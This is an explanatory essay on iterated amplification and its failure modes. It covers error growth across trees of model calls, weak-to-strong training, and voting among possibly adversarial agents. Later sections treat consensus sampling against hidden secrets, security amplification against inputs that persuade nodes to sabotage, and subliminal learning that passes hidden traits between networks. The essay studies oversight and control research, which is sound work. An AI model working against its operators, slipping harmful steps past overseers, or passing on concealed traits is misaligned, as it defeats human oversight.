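Richard Möhn adapted the 2018 code to inject errors into the overseer's work, to learn when amplification and distillation raise the failure rate and when they lower it. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a report on the first experiments, he writes that the network became more reliable than the team training it, a result he calls encouraging. The 2018 networks were always less accurate than their teams, but those teams had no injected errors for distillation to remove.

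Möhn's result shows that c can be below 1, but not that ck can be, which a deep tree requires. The experiment was also very small. According to the code page, *rmoehn/amplification*, the tiny model needs about 4,000 training steps to reach nearly 100% accuracy on permutations, which takes about 25 minutes on an ordinary processor. Möhn writes that the study yielded few insights and that his mistakes made some of the other results useless. He had planned to repeat the test with reinforcement learning but left alignment research in 2020.

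### Students of weaker teachers

Research on language models has examined the same step, learning from a teacher that makes mistakes, on a much larger scale. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to train large ones, as a stand-in for people training systems smarter than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

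(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has closed half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students closed more than 40% of the gap if the teacher was only a little smaller, and almost none if it was tiny. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually closed about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging for iterated amplification because the overseer's job is to judge answers.

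The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and started to overfit to the wrong labels before finishing one pass through the data. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it had little effect or hurt performance when teacher and student were close in size.

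Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which each model labels data for the next larger one. On chess puzzles, going through two intermediate models worked better than going from the smallest to the largest in one step. In preliminary tests, a chain improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. They conjecture that small steps help only where large steps do badly, as they did in chess.

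In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a stronger version of the chess chain. They began with a model of 0.6 billion parameters that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, and worked up to one of 14 billion. At each step, a small extra network used the teacher's internal activity to estimate how likely each of its answers was to be right, and the student trained only on the answers with the highest estimates. About 95% of the answers kept at the first step were correct. The table gives the largest model's score on the test puzzles.

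| Labels | Directly from the smallest model | Through the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Filtered | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The same model scored 40.0% after training on an equal number of correct answers. Filtered labels could beat correct ones partly because the filter favoured easier puzzles, and partly because some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were stronger than the official solutions, according to a chess engine.

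The filter removes errors before distillation starts, but it needs training on questions with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and applied it to others in the same format, which usually worked. But on a hard mathematics collection, only 69% of the answers it kept were correct, and it became less reliable when the task format changed. When people can't check every answer, a team could train a filter on the questions they can check, but would then have to trust it on the rest.

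These chains contain no amplification, and the student improves largely because of what it learned in pretraining. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report results on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge that show this. The 0.6-billion-parameter teacher was wrong 47.4% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter student was wrong 20.6% of the time before training on the teacher's unfiltered labels and 14.0% of the time afterward. A student the same size as the teacher was still wrong 40.8% of the time, or 86% as often as the teacher.

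The student of equal size is the better comparison for iterated amplification, where A[n+1] may be no larger than A[n]. If c were 0.86 and k were 5, the error would more than quadruple in each round. The 0.86 figure doesn't measure c, because many of the small model's errors come from missing knowledge rather than noise. The model was still wrong 38.1% of the time after training on correct answers. But the result does suggest that the large improvements in this research depend on a stronger student, which may not be available in every round.

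*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its mathematical framework, that plain training on a weak model's labels doesn't converge on the right answers, because the labels are biased and not just noisy. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* found that a student's gains depend heavily on how far its knowledge complements the teacher's. Successive networks from the same loop may therefore gain little from each other.

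### Trees of language-model calls

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) was the earliest large test of decomposition with language models. They used a fixed rule to split each novel into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised groups of summaries until only one remained, usually after three levels of combining. The same model was used at every node, and people trained it by writing summaries and comparing its attempts.

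Raters scored whole-book summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model did much worse than people. Whole-book summaries scored clearly lower than the individual steps that produced them, and Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors accumulating at each level.

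An example from Wu and colleagues shows how a single error travels upwards. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and wrote that the character had received a proposal of marriage. The nodes above it worked from the summary, so they could not detect the error. The human raters couldn't either, because they judged each combining step only against the summaries that went into it. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting raters consult the original text might have reduced the accumulation of errors. The models of the time could not read enough text at once to do the same.

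Training at the upper levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first part of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. This may be partly because the model trains on summaries from an earlier version but then has to work with its own, which look different. The recursion ignores this difference because it assumes δ is the same at every level. But further training on single passages generally improved the summaries one level up, as expected if errors pass up from lower levels.

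Wu and colleagues did not take the last step of distilling the tree into one network that reads a whole book. Their experiment therefore measures how errors pass through the tree when it is run, but it can't show whether distillation would have removed any of them. A summary can also be partly right. Each step shortens the text by a factor of about five to ten, so the next level will drop many small errors, along with many correct details.

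Recent systems split work among several language models that can search, run code and use other tools. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of connecting these models across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In independent teams, the members worked alone and the system joined their results. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and cross-checked the results. Members of decentralised teams debated each other, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct exchange between members.

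| Arrangement | Error amplification in the working record | Tasks failed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% |

Kim and colleagues estimate the figure of 17.2 from the text that the models produce while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single model. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 next to its theorem, but the theorem's limit would be 4 for the teams of up to four models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison, so the figure and the limit must measure different things. The amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

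The three arrangements in which members checked each other's results or a coordinator checked them made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single model on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Independent teams made 4.6% more. If a coordinator catches a fraction d of the wrong sub-answers, the factor k in the recursion falls to k(1 − d). With k = 5, and if distillation doesn't help, the coordinator must catch more than 80% of the wrong sub-answers to stop errors from growing.

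However, none of these figures is a direct estimate of k. Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single model the same task, but the recursion relates a team's errors on hard questions to a helper's errors on easier ones. Only the 2018 plots by depth allow that comparison, and they cover permutations.

The study does show that a team's success depends heavily on whether the task divides well. On financial analysis, where members could research filings, news and operations separately, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and an independent team got only 17.0%. In one case, the team assigned separate members to look up a recipe and check the inventory, although a single model could do the whole job in three steps. Kim and colleagues gave teams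 and single models the same total budget of text, so each team member had less text to reason with. Iterated amplification can give a team far more computation than a single helper gets, so its teams might do better. But if a team still did worse than one of its members, the next network would learn from the worse answers.

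## Repairs when every node is the same network

A standard remedy for random computer errors is to run the computation three times and take the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs fail, which has a probability of about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε = 1%. In 2016, Christiano proposed a version for AI agents, which he calls reliability amplification. Iterated amplification needs something like it because a team that relies on several sub-answers fails more often than each of its helpers.

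### Three agents and a vote

Christiano's procedure samples three agents, which discuss the problem and then each propose an action. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. He is most concerned about agents that work against their operator, not agents that make honest mistakes.

If all three agents are trying to help, any of their proposals should do. If two or three are adversarial, the procedure fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε². That leaves the case of exactly one bad agent, which has a probability of about 3ε. Suppose the bad proposal wins in a fraction q of these cases. The total failure rate is then about

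3qε + 3ε².

Choosing among the proposals at random gives q = 1/3, which is no better than using a single agent. If the two good agents always recognise a good proposal, q is 0 and only the 3ε² term remains. Any advantage over chance helps, and at q = 1/30 the vote makes rare failures about ten times rarer.

Majority voting in ordinary computing relies on a single correct answer, which all the working runs will give. But some questions, such as how to plan a city's transit, can have many good answers. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of this agent pick different good answers and can't agree on one, they may be unable to tell which answer is bad, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

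The agents also need similar abilities. In a discussion between two people and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably get its way. Even if the other two reject its proposal, its vote can decide which of their proposals wins, and it can pick the one with a flaw too subtle for them to see. Finally, the agents need enough time. Evaluating each other's proposals leaves them less time to work on the problem, so voting makes the team less capable.

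A sequence of decisions is harder than a single one. Suppose three agents are planning a transit system and must first choose a site for the central interchange. One imagines a ring of trams around its site, another a few deep metro lines and the third a network of buses. Once they have voted for a site, only the agent that proposed it knows the rest of the plan, so the others can't continue it if that agent fails later. Christiano says the agents must develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for each pair to share a plan, if the third agent could arbitrate when the pair disagreed. Developing shared plans demands much more of the agents than approving or rejecting a proposal.

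### When voting pays for itself

Voting gives up some capability for reliability, and an ordinary amplification step does the opposite. Christiano gives a condition under which a mixture of the two gains capability without losing reliability. Suppose a voting step divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ units of capability, while a capability step adds Δ′ units and multiplies the failure rate by R′. After *a* capability steps and *b* voting steps, capability has changed by aΔ′ − bΔ, and the failure rate is R′ᵃ/Rᵇ times what it was. For the first to be positive and the second no greater than 1, we need

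log R′/log R ≤ b/a < Δ′/Δ.

A suitable ratio of voting steps to capability steps exists only if the left end of this range is below the right end, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

A capability step must gain more capability per unit of reliability lost than a voting step loses per unit of reliability restored.

Suppose R′ = 5, which is roughly its value when a team needs five correct sub-answers, and let R = 10 and Δ = Δ′ = 1. Ten capability steps add ten units of capability and multiply the failure rate by 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Seven voting steps then divide the failure rate by 10 million but lose seven units of capability. The net gain is three units, or about 0.3 per capability step. If each voting step cut failures only threefold, the team would need fifteen voting steps and would end up five units less capable than when it started.

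In the ideal case, the condition gets easier to meet as failures become rarer. If voting reduces ε to 3ε², then R is 1/(3ε), which is 33 at a failure rate of 1% and 333 at 0.1%. Christiano expected a smaller, roughly constant R in practice, because aligned agents won't always agree or spot a bad proposal. He thought the condition plausible but far from certain.

### Failures that strike every copy

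These calculations assume that the three agents fail independently, but the nodes in iterated amplification are copies of one distilled network. Suppose a share β of the network's failures strikes all copies at once, while the rest strike them separately. Even if working copies always recognise a good proposal, the failure rate after voting is about

βε + 3((1 − β)ε)².

With ε = 1% and β = 0.3, the first term is 0.3% and the second is 0.015%. The vote reduces failures by a factor of only about three, compared with 33 if the voters were independent. Adding voters barely helps because it can shrink only the second term.

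| Share of failures common to all copies (β) | Failure rate after voting, ε = 1% | Reduction factor R, ε = 1% | Reduction factor R, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 33 | 333 |
| 1% | 0.04% | 25 | 77 |
| 10% | 0.12% | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 0.22% | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 0.31% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 | 1 |

R can't exceed 1/β, however rare failures become. Christiano's condition therefore limits β. If R′ is 5 and a voting step removes as much capability as a capability step adds, R must be greater than 5, so fewer than a fifth of the network's failures can be shared by all copies. Even this limit is optimistic, because a second vote among the same copies can't remove the shared failures that the first vote left.

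An average failure rate of 1% is compatible with any value of β. A network might fail on a random 1% of its attempts at every question, in which case voting would work very well, or it might always fail on the same 1% of questions, in which case voting would not help. Voting can even make things worse. If the network gets a question wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three independent attempts will be wrong 78% of the time.

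Christiano's formal statement of the problem avoids this difficulty by sampling from a distribution over policies, where a policy is a complete rule for responding to any input. Each sampled policy is benign with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε, and a benign policy has to behave well on every input. When a reader objected that three identical agents can't be usefully combined, Christiano agreed and pointed to this definition.

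A trained network is a single draw from such a distribution, even if it runs on three machines. To get three draws, developers would have to train three networks in every round, tripling the work of distillation. The networks would need at least different starting weights, and preferably different training data or designs. But they would all learn from the same kind of team, so a flaw in the team's answers could reach all three.

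Training for the team's approval gives some protection without a vote. Christiano points out that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward by only about 0.01, so the network should still learn to avoid actions that the overseer strongly disapproves of. This protection also requires the failures to be random. If the overseer always approves of a particular harmful action, that action earns the full reward every time.

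### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Training several networks helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

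On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and a shared architecture by about eight. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

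These figures don't estimate β, which depends on how often models fail together, whether or not their wrong answers match. But matching answers matter in a vote. Two models that make the same mistake will outvote a third that is right, while three that are wrong in different ways will split the vote, which may alert the overseer.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is:

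κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show, so κ is 0 when the models are independent and rises towards 1 as more of their mistakes coincide. The paper compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that κ increased with capability. If this trend continues, voting will be least effective among the strongest models.

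The same paper has a worse result for Christiano's scheme, in which the agents also judge each other's proposals. The researchers had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Judges like these would tend to approve a bad proposal based on a mistake they would also make, which raises q as well as β.

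Researchers had already tried training several networks as reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to predict what people would prefer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed on answers that had been selected for a high score from one of them. Models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less than models that didn't.

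Groups of five reward models with separate pretraining were better training signals than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both were better than a single model. This suggests that in iterated amplification, fine-tuning one base model three times in each round would provide less protection than three networks would suggest. Separate pretraining is far more expensive, and it didn't remove biases that every model in the group shared. Because of these biases, systems trained on the combined scores still wrote summaries that were too short when the scores measured factual accuracy and too long when they measured quality.

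Voting by copies of one model can still work when the copies' answers vary. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, presented at a workshop in August 2026) describes tests of a scheme in which identical checkers vote on an answer and the system generates a new one if too few approve. The checkers differ only in the random choices they make while writing. In one test, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts, but when four of six checkers had to approve, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. In the other test, an older model revealed a password 22% of the time without the scheme and 3.2% of the time with it.

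Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially as the system does more checking, provided that at least one safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. If an unsafe answer has the highest approval rate, a stricter vote will select it more reliably. Even when a safe answer ranks highest, persuasive wrong answers increase the amount of checking needed. Watts and Sokol estimated that reducing the failure rate on the mathematics problem to one in a trillion would take 50 times the resources of an unchecked answer if all wrong answers were equally likely to win approval, and 109 times if some were more persuasive than others. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, which came from one problem and one attack. For long answers, it is also impossible to confirm that a safe answer has the highest approval rate, because there are too many possible answers to test.

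### Accepting only what several models would produce

Votes depend on judging an answer by reading it, but some harms are invisible to any reader, such as a message hidden in an image or some security flaws in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead uses the probability that each model would have produced the same answer.

Their procedure takes m models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws an answer y from it, and asks every model how likely it was to give y. It then accepts y with probability

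(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all m probabilities).

If it rejects y, it tries again, and after T failed attempts it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and two are safe. The models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. The two lowest average 0.009 and all three average 0.010, so the answer has a 90% chance of acceptance. Now suppose the third model produces an answer with a secret hidden in it, although nobody can see anything wrong with the answer. The third model gives it a probability of 0.01 and the safe models give it 10⁻¹², so its chance of acceptance is about three in ten billion.

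Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most T times the average for the s safest models, whatever the other models do. If the safe models produce a harmful answer once in a billion times and T is 10, the limit is one in a hundred million. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) explains that the guarantee is useful only for very rare harms. If the safe models go wrong 5% of the time, the same T gives a limit of 50%, which is too high to be useful.

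The procedure sometimes returns no answer, however. How often this happens depends on how much the safe models overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that answer. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the chance of getting no answer is at most 0.9ᵀ after T attempts, which is 35% for ten attempts and 4% for thirty. With long texts, even two safe models may almost never give similar probabilities to the same wording, so the procedure would nearly always return nothing. Safe models overlap much more easily on short answers such as yes or no. Iterated amplification may therefore suit the method, since it can break a long task into questions with short answers.

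In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used two ordinary sources of images and a third that hid a 20-digit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Their procedure returned no unsafe images for 30 prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. However, both ordinary sources were the same image model, so their outputs overlapped completely. The procedure would refuse more often with separately trained models.

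A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a variant that refuses less often. When it runs out of attempts, it tosses a coin and either refuses or returns one of the better-scoring answers it rejected. This halves the refusals but weakens the worst-case guarantee, because the original procedure already has the best possible trade-off between refusals and worst-case risk.

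The method does nothing for copies of one network. Three copies of A[n] all assign the same probability to any given answer, so the ratio is always 1 and the procedure accepts the first answer it draws. Like voting, the method would need separately trained networks, and the limit on refusals would hold only if most of them were safe. The guarantee also covers only a single question at a time, so small risks add up over the many calls that iterated amplification makes.

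### Small questions for each node

Some failures depend on the input rather than on chance. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a clever argument that convinces a person to sabotage a group project. The same argument would convince all ten members of a team made of copies of that person. He calls such an input an attack, and he uses "security amplification" to mean building a team that is harder to attack than its members.

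He proposes preventing any node from seeing the whole input. Each node gets a small piece, or a description with references to pieces that other nodes hold. He imagines an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In his scheme, no node needs to read the phrase. One node might handle only the message "the claim that [x] has property [y]", while others handle what x and y stand for. To get the phrase in front of a node, an attacker would have to manipulate the nodes into writing it.

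This works only if splitting a question gives simpler questions and the simplest ones are safe. Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as

K(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that H would come up with Q when picking questions at random without malicious intent. He assumes that half the time, H picks a random question and then takes one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion that comes up in many contexts is therefore likely, and so simple. "When did this happen?", for example, could come up when H asks whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1/(2N). With 16 subquestions, each must leave out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano is sure that this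 isn't the right definition of complexity and expects somebody to find a better one.

Small questions also make testing possible. Ten people who each try a new question every 30 seconds would get through about two million a year. Christiano thinks a deliberate search would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as fast as random sampling, so a test equivalent to 100 million random questions is realistic. He would feel fairly safe if H handled only 100 million different questions, and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. A limit of 100 million is severe, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows that many two-word phrases. With so few questions, developers could record H's response to each one and replace H with a lookup table.

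Such an overseer loses many human abilities. Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai, a regular critic of the scheme, in which a good translator has to read the whole sentence and often can't explain their word choices. If no node may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and eventually the team may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss, provided that the team can still learn to use outside help safely and that enough small steps can add up to arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. It is an open question whether small steps can add up in this way.

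Christiano has some evidence from a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows and a judge may look at only one pixel. One player says the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then must defend the claim about the ears with claims about lines and angles, and so on down to the pixel. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest player could win quite easily. If so, a team could recognise a cat without any member seeing the picture, though not in the way a person does.

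### Harmless steps that form a harmful program

In 2018, Christiano offered a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One response argued that the tree could be attacked even if every node were protected. Nodes that pass references to each other can form a Turing-complete system, which can run any computer program given enough time and memory. One reference holds the program's memory and another marks the place where it is reading. An attacker could then hide a program in the input. Each node would carry out one harmless-looking step, but the tree as a whole would produce whatever the attacker wanted.

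Return-oriented programming is a precedent from computer security. The attacker adds no code to a program but makes it run fragments of its own code in a new order. The online catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists many systems that can run arbitrary programs although nobody designed them to, and argues that almost any sufficiently complex system may be able to do this unless its designers take care to prevent it. William Saunders, another participant in the discussion, added that small questions may make such an attack harder to notice. A node given only two words can't detect that they belong to a malicious program.

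The objection shows that a tree could run an attacker's program, but not that it would. An ordinary computer can also run any program, but it doesn't normally run the text of a letter that somebody opens on it. The critic acknowledged this distinction but expected that it would be hard to keep any team able to answer general questions from running programs. Saunders suggested that we might have to accept this and hope that attacks are hard to find or rarely succeed. That is close to Christiano's original goal, since he measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input.

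Christiano's defence against magic phrases might also help here. He suggests randomly varying the nodes' behaviour so that an attacker can't predict exactly what they will write. If each step of a hidden program had a 1% chance of going differently, a program of 1,000 steps would finish undisturbed only about once in 23,000 attempts. But legitimate computations can also take 1,000 steps, and any redundancy that protects them could protect the attacker's program too.

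Christiano also acknowledges that harmful patterns could spread through a group whose members all behave well. He thinks applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, but says the tools to analyse it are missing. He later concluded that splitting up inputs in this way can't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

Distillation adds a difficulty that the argument about small questions doesn't cover. Christiano wants early teams to split sentences into words and later teams to split long messages into sentences, with a network from an earlier round reading each sentence whole. In later rounds, the limit on what each node sees no longer provides the protection, so the network must have learned to handle whole sentences as safely as the team that read them in pieces. Christiano says security amplification with distillation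 removes only the weaknesses that came from H and leaves any that training introduces. Every copy of the network will have the weaknesses introduced by training.

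## Systematic defects that pass from one network to the next

Voting, and distillation's tendency to drop noise, work only against failures that vary from one call to the next. A systematic defect is a flaw in the network itself, so every copy has it. In 2018, Luca Rade argued that iterated amplification would multiply such defects, a process Rade called hidden error amplification. Rade assumed that the overseer H always behaves corrigibly, that voting works as intended, that copies never collude, and that other techniques prevent rare catastrophic behaviour. Even then, Rade thought the scheme would fail because of mistakes too subtle for the team to recognise.

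### Hidden error amplification

Suppose A[1] tends to leave out doubts when a question seems to call for a firm answer. H and many copies of A[1] then plan a transit system. The missing doubts lead to an optimistic passenger forecast in one answer, a thin safety margin in another, and a tunnel budget with no money for delays in a third. A[2] trains on these answers. When the next team reviews A[2]'s work, the team's helpers leave out the same doubts, so nothing looks wrong. Voting keeps each new network close to this shifted standard without restoring H's original one.

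Distillation can drop mistakes that have no pattern, but a network will learn a consistent flaw as it would any other pattern. The flaw can also spread through sub-answers, as random errors do. If each answer uses five sub-answers and distillation copies faithfully, a flaw in 1% of sub-answers could grow to affect 72% of the team's answers after three rounds.

Other parts of Rade's argument are weaker. The thousands of copies run in each round all contain the same error, so they don't add thousands of small steps to a random walk, as Rade describes. The argument also requires the flaw to stay hidden as it spreads. One optimistic forecast in a hundred is easy to miss, but if most forecasts are optimistic, somebody may compare them with passenger counts from existing lines. The argument is therefore strongest for flaws that nobody can check against real-world data.

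Rade's remaining steps depend on the assumption that networks learn corrigibility only as behaviour. A[n+1] is trained on corrigible answers but not on the concept behind them, so it learns an approximation that may fail in unfamiliar situations, and A[n+2] then learns an approximation of that. This is plausible for a network that starts from random weights, as in the original scheme. But a language model trained on a great deal of human writing probably already has some concept of helping people and accepting correction. H's examples might only have to show it which concept to use, though it may still not act on that concept.

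Christiano bases his hope that corrigible teams will correct drift on the kind of successors corrigible agents prefer. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he grants that an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences may pass the distortion on, because agents generally prefer successors that share their own preferences. But a corrigible agent, he argues, prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it is slightly wrong about what those are. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

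A simple model shows where he and Rade disagree. Let d[n] be how far network n has departed from what H wants. If each round corrects a fraction s of the inherited departure and adds a new one of size b, then

d[n+1] = (1 − s)d[n] + b.

The total departure settles at b/s, where b is the departure each round adds and s is the fraction each round corrects. If each round corrects a fifth, the total never exceeds 5b. But a team can't correct a departure it can't detect, so for a hidden departure s is zero and the total grows by b every round, even if the team is willing to fix it.

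Critics have doubted Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a basin of attraction for other reasons. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* says that corrigibility is supposed to tolerate more error than values do, but warns that this advantage may prove illusory on closer study. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* interprets the basin as engineers testing a system, finding problems and fixing them, with corrigibility needed so that the system doesn't interfere. On that reading, the correction comes largely from the engineers' tests, which miss hidden errors.

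### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Rade's argument concerns flaws that show up in the team's answers, however subtly. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can also pass between networks through answers unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They instructed a language model to love a particular animal and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. This model, the teacher, wrote 30,000 continuations. A filter removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000. They trained a student, which was a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, to produce these continuations. A control student trained on numbers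 from a model that had no favourite animal. Finally, they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

The students often picked up the teacher's preference, including preferences for particular people. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

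The effect was weaker when the teacher continued chess openings instead of number sequences. For elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen's students named the animal less often than the controls did. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in the French model Ministral. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process images, where it grew as students trained on more of the teacher's data.

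### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. A simplified version needs only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On a given input, this change alters the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how much each output responds to each weight. The student still has the weights θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One small training step that reduces the squared gap changes the student's weights by

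ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this by Δ:

Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or stays the same distance from it. This holds even if the input is a list of numbers and Δ came from training on text about owls. If the two networks start from different weights, most of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to the trait, and the derivation fails.

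The theorem covers only a small first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a full training run stays aligned with the teacher once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora tested longer runs in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's values for those three outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

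At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean identical directions), but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the shared component, accuracy fell to 10% while the student matched the three outputs just as well, so its ability to recognise digits had built up from many small changes. A developer could use the same method to block a trait, but only a known one, because it requires calculating which direction strengthens the trait.

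In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a single direction in the network's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats shifts a teacher's activity by a roughly constant vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between them.

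A teacher's preference can still pass to a student that started from a different pretrained network. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many teacher-student pairs of small Pythia models and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When both models started from the same pretrained network, 97% of students passed this test, and their median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the pretrained networks differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training text, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

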